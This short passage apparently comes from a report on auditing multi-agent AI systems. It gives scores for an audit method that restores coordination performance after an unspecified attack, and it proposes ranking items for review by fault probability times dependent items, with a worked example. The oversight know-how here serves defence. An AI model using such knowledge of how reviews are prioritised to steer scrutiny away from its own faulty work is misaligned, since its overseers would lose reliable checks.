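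In a test on coordination tasks, an attack cut the agents' average score from 0.82 to 0.44. BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82, while a method that audited agents in every round reached 0.84. BRA-Audit used 17% less text overall. The auditors were AI agents, so the saving was in computing, and the results don't show how well the rule would direct human reviewers.

The weight also doesn't include the probability that an item is faulty. An overseer of research agents could instead multiply that probability by the number of items a fault would affect, counting the item itself. An analysis with a 10% chance of a fault and 20 dependent items would score 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, while a write-up with a 35% chance and one dependent item would score 0.35 × 2 = 0.7. The analysis would get the day of review, even though the monitor rated the write-up as more suspicious.
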